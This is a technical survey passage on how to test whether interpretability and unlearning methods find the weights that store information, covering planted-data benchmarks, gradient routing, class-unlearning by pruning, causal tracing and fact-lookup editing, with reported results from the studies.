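Repeatability doesn't prove correctness either. Wanda's ranking of weight rows was almost perfectly repeatable but misleading. Labels that survive bootstrap resampling can also fail on a new collection of texts.

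If two runs return sets with no weights in common, the sets can't both contain all the weights that encode a class. But this instability doesn't affect the claim that a particular edit reduces looping, because a researcher can test that edit directly, as Lazaridis and colleagues did.

Removal experiments can often show why two runs disagree. The researcher removes the first run's set of weights, then the second's, then both, and compares the damage each time with that from removing a matched random set. If the behaviour survives the removal of either set but not both, each set can compensate for the loss of the other. If removing either set alone destroys the behaviour, the network needs both, and each run found only part of the answer. If removing the second set never does more damage than removing random weights, whether or not the first set has also been removed, the second run was probably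 wrong.

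## Tests on networks where the location is known in advance

Removal experiments show whether a network needs certain weights, but not whether a localisation method found the weights where training stored a piece of information. Comparing two methods doesn't show this either. Suppose integrated gradients picks 100 neurons for a fact and a learned mask picks 90 of them. Both methods could be right, or both could favour neurons that are very active on almost any text. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, call such checks circular because they measure only how much two methods agree.

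Researchers can test a localization method by writing information into weights chosen in advance and checking whether the method finds those weights. Toy networks with known mechanisms allow a similar check, but the first approach also works in language models with billions of weights.

### Planting a sentence

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, ran the first systematic test of this kind. They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and four language models trained on older text. For each sentence, they took a separate copy of the model and randomly picked 1% or 0.1% of the MLP units across all layers. They then trained only those units' outgoing weights until the model could recite the sentence.

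A localisation method then had to identify the planted units, and its score was recall, the share of them that it found. If 100 of 10,000 units are planted and the method selects 100 units, 30 of which are planted, its recall is 30%.

The test covered five methods:

- Activations multiplies the size of a unit's activation by the length of its outgoing column.
- Zero-Out removes each unit in turn and measures how much worse the model predicts the sentence.
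- Integrated gradients works as described earlier, with zero as the baseline.
- Slimming learns a mask that keeps the sentence intact while using as few units as possible.
- Hard Concrete also learns a mask, but pushes its values close to 0 or 1.

A second benchmark used text that models had memorised during ordinary pretraining. Chang and colleagues collected 505 such sequences for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT2-XL, including famous quotations, software licences and contact details. In every layer except the lowest, they removed the 0.5% of units that a method ranked highest, then measured how many tokens of the sequence the model still predicted correctly. Nobody knows where the models store these sequences, so this is a removal test like those in earlier sections. The table shows results on both benchmarks for the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights.

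| Method | Recall, 1% of units planted | Recall, 0.1% planted | Accuracy lost on the target sequence (points) | Accuracy lost on other memorised sequences (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 34.3% | 48.5% | 53.2 | 10.5 |
| Slimming | 37.0% | 48.3% | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.6% | 18.0% | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Zero-Out | 10.6% | 16.5% | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| Activations | 7.8% | 21.6% | 25.5 | 6.1 |
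| Random units | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All five methods did far better than chance. Over all the models, Hard Concrete ranked first on both benchmarks, Slimming second, Zero-Out and integrated gradients in the middle, and Activations last. The lower part of this ranking is uncertain, since Activations beat integrated gradients in both Pythia models when only 0.1% of units were planted.

Chang and colleagues think the learned masks performed best because they account for many units at once. The Zero-Out results support this, since its top-ranked units were not the most damaging ones to remove together.

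Even the best method, Hard Concrete, missed many planted units. When it selected only as many units as had been planted, it found between 30% and 56% of them, depending on the model and the number planted. When it selected five times as many, its recall in the 2.8-billion-weight model rose to 72% with 1% planted and 87% with 0.1%. Deleting all the units on such a list would remove most of the planted ones, but at least four out of five deleted units would be ones that had learned nothing about the sentence.

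Some of these "wrong" units may still help produce the planted sentence, because the model presumably uses units for English grammar and common words that it had before the planting. Recall therefore measures whether a method finds what training changed, which is only part of what the output depends on.

### Neurons shared by several sequences

In the second benchmark, Hard Concrete's removals also lowered accuracy on other sequences, a problem that better recall wouldn't solve. They lowered accuracy on the target by only about 5 points for every point on other sequences. Integrated gradients was more specific, with a ratio of about 14 to 1, although it erased much less of the target.

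The side effects tended to fall on related sequences. In GPT2-XL, removing the neurons that Hard Concrete had found for one mailing address also made the model worse at reciting other addresses. Removing the neurons found for a passage from a poem, Shakespeare or the Bible likewise made it worse at reciting other passages from these sources. The method may have failed to separate related sequences, or the model may use the same neurons for all of them. If the model does share neurons in this way, no method could find a set specific to one address. The tests with planted sentences can't distinguish between these explanations, because each copy of the model contained only one planted sentence.

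Memorised text was also spread over many layers. Chang and colleagues compared removing a fixed number of the neurons ranked highest by integrated gradients from one layer with removing the same number across all layers. Removing them across all layers erased more of the target sequence. The only exception was a layer near the bottom of the network, where removals also badly damaged the other sequences.

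### Deciding the location during training

Freezing most of a model is a crude way to plant information, because the model can learn nothing else at the same time. Masked gradients make it possible to mix the planted data with ordinary training. After each example *x*, training normally moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error *L*. A mask that depends on the example changes the step to

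$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\, m_i(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial w_i}$$

where η is the step size. If *m<sub>i</sub>(x)* is 0, weight *i* still helps to compute the output for *x*, but it learns nothing from it.

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) used this idea to choose where a network would learn something. Their version masks the gradients that flow back through activations, which blocks learning in the weights below. In one experiment, a network compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstructed the pictures from them. They let the digits 0 to 4 train only the first half of this code and the digits 5 to 9 only the second, and added a penalty that kept the code's values small. A separate decoder that received only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced almost the same blur for every picture of a digit from 0 to 4.

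Masking gradients during training also gave a meaning to a single coordinate of a language model's residual stream, where individual coordinates normally have no fixed meaning. Whenever the next token was "California", the mask let the gradient pass through only this coordinate in layers 6 to 18. Of all the tokens' output directions after training, the one for "California" matched this coordinate best, but those for "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" also ranked near the top, although the mask had never applied to them.

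Weights that have learned part of a topic are also active on related examples and reduce the error there, which leaves other weights with less to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. It is useful when nobody can label all the unwanted data. In a small model trained on children's stories, they routed stories about trees and forests into extra units and later deleted those units. When only some of these stories were labelled, this removed more of the topic than training a new model without the labelled stories, but when all of them were labelled, training without them was more robust. The routed model also did worse on stories about other things, and it got worse as more data was routed.

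Results measured immediately after a deletion can be misleading, as a larger test shows. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words connected with virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion weights. Deleting the units raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on general web text. The removal looked specific to virology only after brief training on general text to repair the model. After the researchers then retrained the model on two virology examples, the remaining increases were 0.18 on virology and 0.03 on general text. The routed words alone don't explain this difference, because leaving them out barely changed the increase on virology (0.17).

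### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version that masks the gradients of the weights themselves. It reserves a few attention heads and MLP units in every block for the unwanted topic and treats training data in three ways:

- Examples labelled as unwanted change only the reserved weights.
- Some examples labelled as harmless run with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
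- All other examples train the whole network normally.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. They first tried this on a model with 64 million weights trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted topic. When 144 million tokens of the Spanish text, a fifth of the total, had no label, the finished model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network, though the leakage was greater in smaller models.

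The second test removed biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. One of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each block were enough to hold the topic. Shilov and colleagues compared the result with two models trained without the biology articles, one of which was also trained without articles on related subjects. The table expresses each model's loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 5% means ordinary training would have reached the same loss with 5% less compute, and a negative penalty means the model had a lower loss than the ordinary one.

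| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Leaving out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Leaving out biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |

Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter, but it reduced performance on general topics more. The filtered models did better on those topics because the compute saved by filtering went to further training on the remaining articles.

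Deleting the reserved weights was about as hard to reverse by retraining as never training on the articles. When retrained on a mixture of biology and other text, the masked model took 350 steps to return to the biology loss of an ordinary model, and the two filtered models took 325 and 350. A model treated with RMU, which fine-tunes a finished model to corrupt its internal representations of unwanted text, took only 50.

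The masked model already had an 85% penalty on biology before the deletion, so the small reserved region had never learned the subject properly. This is a problem for anyone who also wants to keep a full version of the model. Looser masking and more reserved units cut the penalty before deletion to 30%, but they also lowered the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%.

These methods require training a network from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapted the idea to already trained mixture-of-experts models, whose experts are alternative MLP blocks. They copy the experts that the model uses more for hazardous texts than for general texts, and weaken the originals. They then train only the copies on hazardous texts, and train the original experts on general texts with the copies switched off. Finally, they delete the copies and apply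 a light round of RMU, because some of the hazardous knowledge remains in the model.

In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the copies lowered accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, by 48.4 points. The model's general knowledge score changed by less than 3 points. After further fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, its hazardous biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. The score of a model treated with the best of nine ordinary unlearning methods rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

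The same approach can confine behaviour, as well as knowledge, to particular weights. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning, sending updates from examples of unwanted behaviour into a set of added weights that can later be removed.

All of these experiments show that a designer can choose where a network stores information. Doing so often reduces performance somewhat, and it doesn't show where the same network would have stored the information otherwise. But it provides a location known in advance, which Chang and colleagues needed for their test, and it can do so for large amounts of data at once.

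### Hiding personal data in six sets of weights

LACUNA uses masked gradients to test unlearning methods. Boglioni and colleagues split 1,200 invented people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, into six groups. Training on each group's details could change only a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. All weights were eligible except those in the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks.

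The researchers continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on 3.4 billion tokens about these people and 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text. The ordinary text trained all the weights. The models' general abilities hardly changed. A classifier meant to identify the planted weights from their values did little better than guessing (an F1 score of 0.485, compared with 0.438), so a method can't find them just by looking for unusual values.

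For each of four kinds of data (email address, phone number, birth city and driver's licence), Boglioni and colleagues selected 100 people to forget and 100 to retain, all of whom the model had memorised. Three groups were to be forgotten and three retained, so the target was 15% of the eligible weights.

They tested three existing methods and an "oracle":

- AlphaEdit changes the output matrices of MLP blocks in a few layers, using a calculation meant to protect other facts.
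- MemFlex uses gradients to choose the parts of the model where the data to forget and the data to retain differ most, and trains only those.
- SimNPO trains the model to give the unwanted answers a low probability, and pushes less as it forgets them.
- OracleGrad raises the error on the data to forget and lowers it on the data to retain, but knows the true mask and makes its edits there.

### What an AUC of 0.515 means

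The precision score is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight changed more than a randomly chosen other weight, with ties counting half. A made-up model with five weights shows how it works.

| Weight | Planted | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 |
| 2 | yes | 0.4 |
| 3 | no | 0.6 |
| 4 | no | 0.3 |
| 5 | no | 0.1 |

There are six pairs of one planted weight and one other weight. The planted weight changed more in five of them. In the sixth, planted weight 2 changed less than weight 3. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Changing every weight equally would give 0.5, and changing only the planted ones would give 1.

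Besides the size of a weight's change, Boglioni and colleagues checked whether an edit reversed what the planting had done, and whether a weight changed more than it did when the same method ran on a model without planted data. For each method, they reported whichever measure gave the highest AUC.

The AUC also depends on what share of the planted weights a method changes. If a method changes a share *p* of them and no other weights, its AUC, with weights ranked by size of change, is (1 + *p*)/2. Changing only 3% of the planted weights would therefore give just 0.515. A score near 0.5 can mean that a method changed the wrong weights, or that it changed very few of the right ones.

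### Forgetting without finding the weights

The table below gives the results for email addresses in the smaller model. The second and third columns show how many tokens of the correct answer the model still produced, and the fourth shows the average change on four tests of general ability.

| Method | Still recalled, data to forget | Still recalled, data to retain | General ability (points) | AUC |
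|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | +1.0 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | −2.9 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | −9.0 | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | −1.3 | 0.915 |

SimNPO erased most of the addresses but changed the planted weights hardly more than the others. MemFlex seems to have spared the data to retain, but the average probability of those answers was only 1.7%, compared with 99.9% for the oracle. The correct tokens were still the most likely, though by a much smaller margin.

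Each method's AUC barely varied across the four kinds of data and the two models. It was 0.500 or 0.501 for AlphaEdit and MemFlex, 0.512 to 0.516 for SimNPO, and 0.910 to 0.915 for the oracle. Forgetting varied much more, and knowing the mask didn't always help.

| Model and data | Still recalled after SimNPO | Still recalled after OracleGrad | General knowledge (MMLU), SimNPO | General knowledge (MMLU), OracleGrad |
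|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, email | 17.7% | 1.6% | −1.8 | −1.2 |
| 1B, phone | 1.7% | 6.3% | −2.6 | −0.9 |
| 1B, birth city | 6.8% | 0.0% | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 1B, licence | 0.9% | 0.1% | −2.9 | −1.1 |
| 7B, email | 9.8% | 1.6% | −28.8 | −1.5 |
| 7B, phone | 1.1% | 11.0% | −30.8 | −0.4 |
| 7B, birth city | 4.4% | 0.0% | −26.8 | −1.3 |
| 7B, licence | 0.6% | 0.1% | −25.1 | +0.7 |

SimNPO erased phone numbers more thoroughly than the oracle in both models. The oracle's clearest advantage was that it had fewer side effects, especially in the larger model, where SimNPO lowered general knowledge by at least 25 points. The oracle also preserved all the data meant to be retained in every case, while SimNPO lost more than a quarter of it when the smaller model had to forget birth cities.

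To test whether the data was gone, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models on personal data about other people, then counted how many of the 100 people had their details leaked at least once in 200 attempts. Many email addresses leaked after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO and fewest after the oracle. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO and the oracle were equally resistant. The same people's licences leaked after both, which suggests that some records are hard to erase by any method. MemFlex was otherwise easy to reverse, but in the larger model no phone numbers leaked after it.

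Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise edits can make unlearning more robust. The email results fit this, but the oracle differs from SimNPO in both its training objective and its mask. The study lacks a matched random control, which would apply the oracle's objective to a random 15% of the weights. The results for licences and phone numbers also show that unlearning can resist this attack even when the AUC is only about 0.515.

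### Does planted data resemble natural storage?

The planted weights are scattered at random, which may be very different from what ordinary training produces. About 15% of the weights in every large matrix, and in a typical row, are targets, so no matrix, head or unit contains noticeably more of the data than the others. AlphaEdit and MemFlex begin by choosing parts of the model, which can't raise their scores here. They were no more precise within the parts they could edit, but neither method was designed to pick out scattered single weights.

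Networks probably store what they learn in a more structured way than information planted in random weights. The small circuits of neurons that Arora and colleagues found would be hard to explain if each function were spread evenly over random weights. Chang and colleagues planted sentences in whole outgoing columns, which suits methods that rank units, and all five methods did much better than chance. This result is compatible with that of the random-weight study, because the two studies planted information in different forms and tested different methods.

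Boglioni and colleagues also planted data in whole heads and MLP units, and the models memorised it about as well as data planted in scattered weights. They chose scattered weights because this approach works with any architecture. Repeating the unlearning tests with data planted in whole heads and MLP units would show how much of the failure is due to the scattering.

The size of the masks is another sign that the storage is artificial. With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, neither model memorised enough of the data to be usable, and with 5% both memorised less than when all weights could learn. Boglioni and colleagues caution that ordinary models may not store memories in any small set of weights. If so, an oracle for natural knowledge would have no small mask to use, and its advantage in these tests would be hard to reproduce.

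LACUNA also doesn't test attribution methods directly, because its AUC measures where unlearning edits fall. SimNPO has no localization step. AlphaEdit normally uses a search called causal tracing to choose its layers, but Boglioni and colleagues reused layers suggested by earlier work instead of running the search on their models. They didn't test integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation. Since they released the models and masks, others could score each weight with these methods and compute the AUC directly from the scores, without editing the model.

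## Removing a class or a fact through its assigned weights

Planted data can show whether a method finds the weights that training changed. Someone who wants to delete a class or a fact also needs to know whether changing the assigned weights removes it, and whether changing other weights would work as well. Image classifiers are the easiest place to start because accuracy on the deleted class seems to show clearly whether a change worked.

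### Suppressing the channels that respond to a class

Gong, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning*, remove a class from a convolutional network in well under a second. Their method treats each convolutional layer separately:

1. Run images of the target class through the network and record each channel's highest activation in each image. Average these peaks over the images, then do the same for images of the other classes.
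2. Subtract the average for the other classes from the average for the target class, and rank the channels by the difference.
3. Select the top few per cent and shrink the filters that produce them.
4. Measure accuracy on test images of the forgotten class and, separately, of the retained classes.

The ranking is the contrast between target and other inputs described earlier, with peak activations as the scores. If the method selects *N* channels, it multiplies the filter ranked *k*th by 1 − *S<sub>k</sub>*, with

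$$S_k = \max\left(s,\; 1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)$$

The setting *s* is the minimum shrinkage. With *s* = 0.4 and five selected channels, the filters keep 20%, 40%, 60%, 60% and 60% of their original size.

The method works much better on networks that Gong and colleagues trained for it with an added penalty, ‖*WW*<sup>⊤</sup> − *I*‖, where each row of *W* lists the weights of one filter and *I* is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when all filters in a layer are perpendicular and have length 1, so it discourages channels from duplicating one another. The table shows the results when they removed one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from a ResNet-18.

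| Channels suppressed | Special training, forgotten class | Special training, other classes | Ordinary training, forgotten class | Ordinary training, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.7% | 93.8% | 92.4% | 92.3% |
| 3% | 16.1% | 91.9% | 76.4% | 92.2% |
| 5% | 0.0% | 90.3% | 43.3% | 89.6% |

An ordinary network that lost as much accuracy on the other classes still recognised 43% of the images. The main result therefore applies to networks designed to allow deletion, and is weaker evidence about a network that is already trained.

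Even with special training, the selected channels also served other classes. When Gong and colleagues set the selected filters to zero instead of shrinking them, accuracy on the other nine classes fell to 66.5%. Shrinking the filters apparently lowered the target class's score below those of competing classes while preserving most of the information used to recognize the other classes. After shrinkage, a few passes of fine-tuning, taking 16 seconds, raised accuracy on the other classes from 90.3% to 92.5%.

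### Relevance scores and learned masks

In *Zero-shot Class Unlearning via Layer-wise Relevance Analysis and Neuronal Path Perturbation* (2024), Chang, Zhu and colleagues choose neurons by layer-wise relevance propagation. For each of a few dozen images of the class to be removed, they list the most relevant neurons in one fully connected layer. They count how often each neuron appears in these lists and set the incoming weights of the most frequent ones to zero.

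When Chang and colleagues disabled 10% of the layer's neurons in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the target class fell from 99% to 67%. Disabling 20% reduced it to 11%, and disabling 25% reduced it to 3%. Accuracy on the other classes stayed at 97% or 98%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, disabling 10% of the neurons reduced accuracy on the target class to 1%. Chang and colleagues suggest that a network with more classes has less redundancy.

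Four versions of the relevance rule gave almost identical results, but the method of disturbing the neurons made a large difference. Adding random noise to the relevant neurons left accuracy on the target class at 95% and lowered it to 79% on the others. Disturbing the neurons identified as relevant to a class therefore doesn't always hurt that class most.

Poppi, Sarto and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Class Unlearning for Image Classification via Weight Filtering*, learn masks for all classes at once. Each layer gets a table with one row per class and one column per filter, and the original weights stay frozen. To forget "dog", the network multiplies its filters by the numbers in the "dog" row, which lie between 0 and 1. Training minimises

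$$\sum_{\text{retained}} L + \lambda \sum_{\text{forgotten}} \frac{1}{L}$$

where *L* is the classification error. The second term becomes small when the error on the forgotten class becomes large. A further penalty keeps most filters on.

The next table compares the three approaches on CIFAR-10. The last column is the accuracy of a network trained from scratch without the class.

| Method and network | Forgotten class | Other classes | Other classes, retrained network |
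|---|---|---|---|
| Channel suppression, ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 90.3% | 92.3% |
| Channel suppression, VGG-16 | 0.0% | 88.6% | 92.6% |
| Relevance, ResNet-50 | 3% | 97% | 96% |
| Learned masks, ResNet-18 | 9.3% | 79.7% | 90.5% |
| Learned masks, VGG-16 | 18.3% | 80.2% | 89.9% |
| Learned masks, small vision transformer | 0.0% | 73.5% | 71.2% |

The rows come from differently trained networks, so small differences between methods mean little. Learning the masks was also a harder task, since one training run had to produce a mask for every class. The paper's text gives 0% for VGG-16, but its results table gives 18.3%. The masks overlapped, too. One filter in VGG-16 contributed to both dogs and horses, and another to cats, deer and dogs.

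### Zero accuracy without forgetting

A much simpler edit also achieves zero accuracy. Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020), in *Machine Unlearning*, write a classifier as

$$h(x) = W f(x)$$

where *f* stands for all the hidden layers and *W* is the final weight matrix, with one row per class. Deleting the row for "airplane" makes it impossible for the network to answer "airplane". Accuracy on that class is then 0%, and images of other classes get the same answers as before unless the network used to mistake them for airplanes. But *f(x)* hasn't changed at all, so a simple classifier that reads the hidden activations can pick out airplanes exactly as well as it could before.

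Baumhauer and colleagues use this deletion as a baseline and propose a better edit, which multiplies *W* by a second matrix chosen so that images of the deleted class spread naturally over the remaining classes. After they removed airplanes from networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average probabilities for airplane pictures closely matched those from networks trained without airplanes. An edit to the last layer can thus imitate a retrained network's outputs while leaving every hidden layer unchanged. Baumhauer and colleagues call an edit "weak unlearning" if the outputs have the same distribution as a retrained network's, and "unlearning" only if the weights do.

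Chang and colleagues acknowledge that changing only the output layer would merely suppress an answer. But their own method changes a single fully connected layer, so all the layers below it produce the same activations as before. Gong and colleagues change every convolutional layer, which may remove more. But accuracy and their privacy test both depend only on the network's outputs. The privacy test is an attack that uses the network's confidence scores to guess whether images were in the training data.

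A stronger test needs a network retrained without the class, which shows how the edited network should behave, and a matched random control. All three pruning studies include a retrained network, at least for their smaller data sets, but none reports a matched random control. The ski-resort ablation also lacked one.

In *PruneForget*, Tai, Zheng and Yeh (2026) removed half the channels in every layer of a ResNet-18 and then fine-tuned it. They chose the channels by dividing the size of the gradient on the data to forget by its size on the data to keep. The resulting network had 100% error on the removed CIFAR-10 class, and its test accuracy was within 0.41 points of a network retrained without the class and then pruned. But a control that used ordinary pruning, which ignored the class when choosing channels, also gave 100% error and came within 0.44 points, so locating the class's channels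 added almost nothing. The fine-tuning presumably used only the remaining classes, which would be enough to make the network stop predicting the removed class.

For the third comparison, an experimenter trains simple classifiers, or probes, to identify the class from hidden-layer activations, one for the edited network and one for the retrained network. The edited network's probe accuracy should match the retrained network's, which is usually well above chance because networks often separate things they were not trained to label, as VGG-16 did with airplanes. Suppose a probe identifies the class with 95% accuracy in the original network, 94% in the edited one and 80% in the retrained one. The edit would then have removed only one of the 15 percentage points that learning the class had added.

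### Causal tracing

A language model uses the output row for "Seattle" whenever that word could come next, so deleting the row to remove a fact about Seattle would also remove the word from the model's vocabulary. Most facts can't be removed this way for the same reason, so researchers try to find where inside the model a fact is stored.

A well-known method is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

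1. Run the prompt normally and record the activations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.1%.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the recorded activation at one token and one layer.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns, which is the same measure as recovery in the study of noisy radar images. If restoring an activation raised the probability to 40%, the effect would be 0.43. In practice, researchers restore several adjacent layers at once, which makes the location less precise. For example, Hase and colleagues restored the outputs of five MLP blocks at a time.

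Causal tracing identifies activations that carry enough information to restore the answer, whereas an edit changes weights. Meng and colleagues used tracing to choose which layer to edit with ROME, a method that adds a rank-one matrix to the output matrix of one MLP block so that the model gives a new answer. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion weights, they chose layer 6 based on averaged tracing results.

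### Whether tracing predicts where to edit

If tracing finds where each fact is stored, an edit should work best at the layers where that fact has a large tracing effect. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J already knew. They edited each fact at nine different layers and calculated

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where *p* is the probability of the new, false answer. Raising it from 2% to 51% would give a score of 0.5.

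At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite (correlation −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. A regression then measured how well the edited layer and the tracing effect predicted the score.

| Used for the prediction | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Edited layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer was known, tracing explained only another 0.1% of the variation.

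ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation among the others for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three more editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all of these, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing's contribution was clearest in an artificial task that, like tracing, used noisy prompts. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle MLP layer worked better than following the tracing results.

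Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit at one layer can override information from others. Their results show that where information flows is a different question from where to intervene, but they don't conclude that tracing is wrong about the flow.

### Unlearning in the right place and in a random place

Tracing might also fail as a guide because it finds the wrong place. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ruled out this possibility by choosing the place themselves. They tried to make two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, forget a tenth of a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors.

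They first tested three existing localisation methods. Each method selected 10% of the outgoing columns in the MLP blocks, and training changed only those columns. For comparison, they ran the same unlearning method on a random 10% of the columns. The score is based on how easily the answers can be extracted. It combines forgetting and retention over the whole course of unlearning, and higher is better.

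| Columns changed | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |

Randomly chosen columns did best in both models. WAGLE normally scores single weights and MemFlex scores whole modules, so Lee and colleagues had to adapt both methods to score columns, which may have put these methods at a disadvantage.

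The controlled experiment had three steps:

1. Train the model on the data to retain. The result is the ideal end point, because it has never seen the data to forget.
2. Pick a random 10% of the columns and train only these on the data to forget.
3. Unlearn that data by changing either the same columns or an equally large random set that doesn't overlap with them.

The second set is the matched random control that the LACUNA benchmark lacks. Lee and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on both models with two measures, making 16 comparisons, and repeated each with five random seeds. The columns known to hold the data did better in nine comparisons and the random columns in seven. The smallest *p*-value was 0.31, so differences of this size would be common even if the location made no difference. Five seeds can't rule out a small advantage, but they would have shown a large one.

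Lee and colleagues then considered whether the unlearning methods were the problem, since these methods depend only on the model's final answers. They instead trained the columns to reproduce the ideal model's MLP outputs in every layer. Random columns could do this about as well as the columns that held the data.

A made-up example shows how that is possible. Suppose learning a fact added 3 to unit 1's outgoing weight, and a question about the fact gives unit 1 an activation of 2 and unit 2 an activation of 3. The learned change then adds 6 to the output. Lowering unit 2's outgoing weight by 2 subtracts 6, so the output returns to what it was before the fact was learned, although unit 1's weight still includes the added 3. On an input that activates only unit 1, the effect of the learned change would reappear. With tens of thousands of columns to adjust, training can find changes that cancel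 the learned change on many inputs at once, but they are not guaranteed to cancel it on very different inputs.

The experiment therefore shows that unlearning does not require changing the columns that hold the data, at least by these measures. Lee and colleagues caution that ordinary training updates all weights, so a model that learned the data normally might behave differently.

### Editing the source of a fact

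Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) report in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that location does matter if one looks for the components that look up a fact. They argue that methods such as causal tracing score components by their effect on the final answer, and so favour those that turn stored information into a word. Earlier MLP blocks look up the information. When a model reads an athlete's name, for example, these blocks add the athlete's sport to the residual stream, where later components can use it for any kind of question.

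To find the MLP blocks that look up an athlete's sport, Guo and colleagues trained probes to predict the sport from the activations after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in two other models, so the researchers attributed the lookup to the MLP blocks in those layers. For facts that don't fall into a few categories, they first identified the components that directly affect the answer, then the MLP blocks that affect it through those components.

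The overlap with other methods was limited. For a set of 16 such facts, causal tracing selected 36% of the weights in the lookup blocks, and attribution patching, a faster gradient-based approximation, selected 9%.

They then fine-tuned only the selected components to make the model forget every basketball player's sport. The table shows accuracy afterwards, where lower is better in the first two columns and higher is better in the last two.

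| Components trained | Basketball players, original prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100% | 60.2% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
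| All components | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

Attribution patching seems to remove the fact perfectly when tested only on the original prompt, but the model still chose the right sport in more than three quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Fact lookup did far better. Training the whole model came fairly close to fact lookup, with 19.6% accuracy on multiple choice and slightly lower general knowledge. Much of fact lookup's advantage over causal tracing therefore comes from avoiding a bad location.

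The random components in this table are a weak control because editing them hardly worked even on the original prompt. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for fact lookup, causal tracing and the whole model in their editing experiments, but gave random components the rate tuned for causal tracing. Those experiments, which replaced facts with false ones, also included randomly chosen MLP blocks, and fact lookup again held up best on multiple-choice questions. Removed knowledge can also return with further training, and when this was tested, random and unrestricted edits were competitive with fact lookup.

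Probe results supported the view that the fact-lookup edits had changed the source of the fact. After these edits, probes in early layers mostly could not read the original sport, whereas after edits guided by causal tracing they could still read it almost perfectly. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since changing a late layer can't affect the activations of earlier ones. The difference still matters in practice because later components can use any information the early layers supply.

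### Concept vectors and single examples

In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) converted parameter vectors, such as the outgoing column of an MLP unit, into scores for every token in the vocabulary. If a column's highest-scoring tokens were "wand", "wizard" and "spell", the column would probably encode something about magic. They called such columns concept vectors and collected hundreds from two language models.

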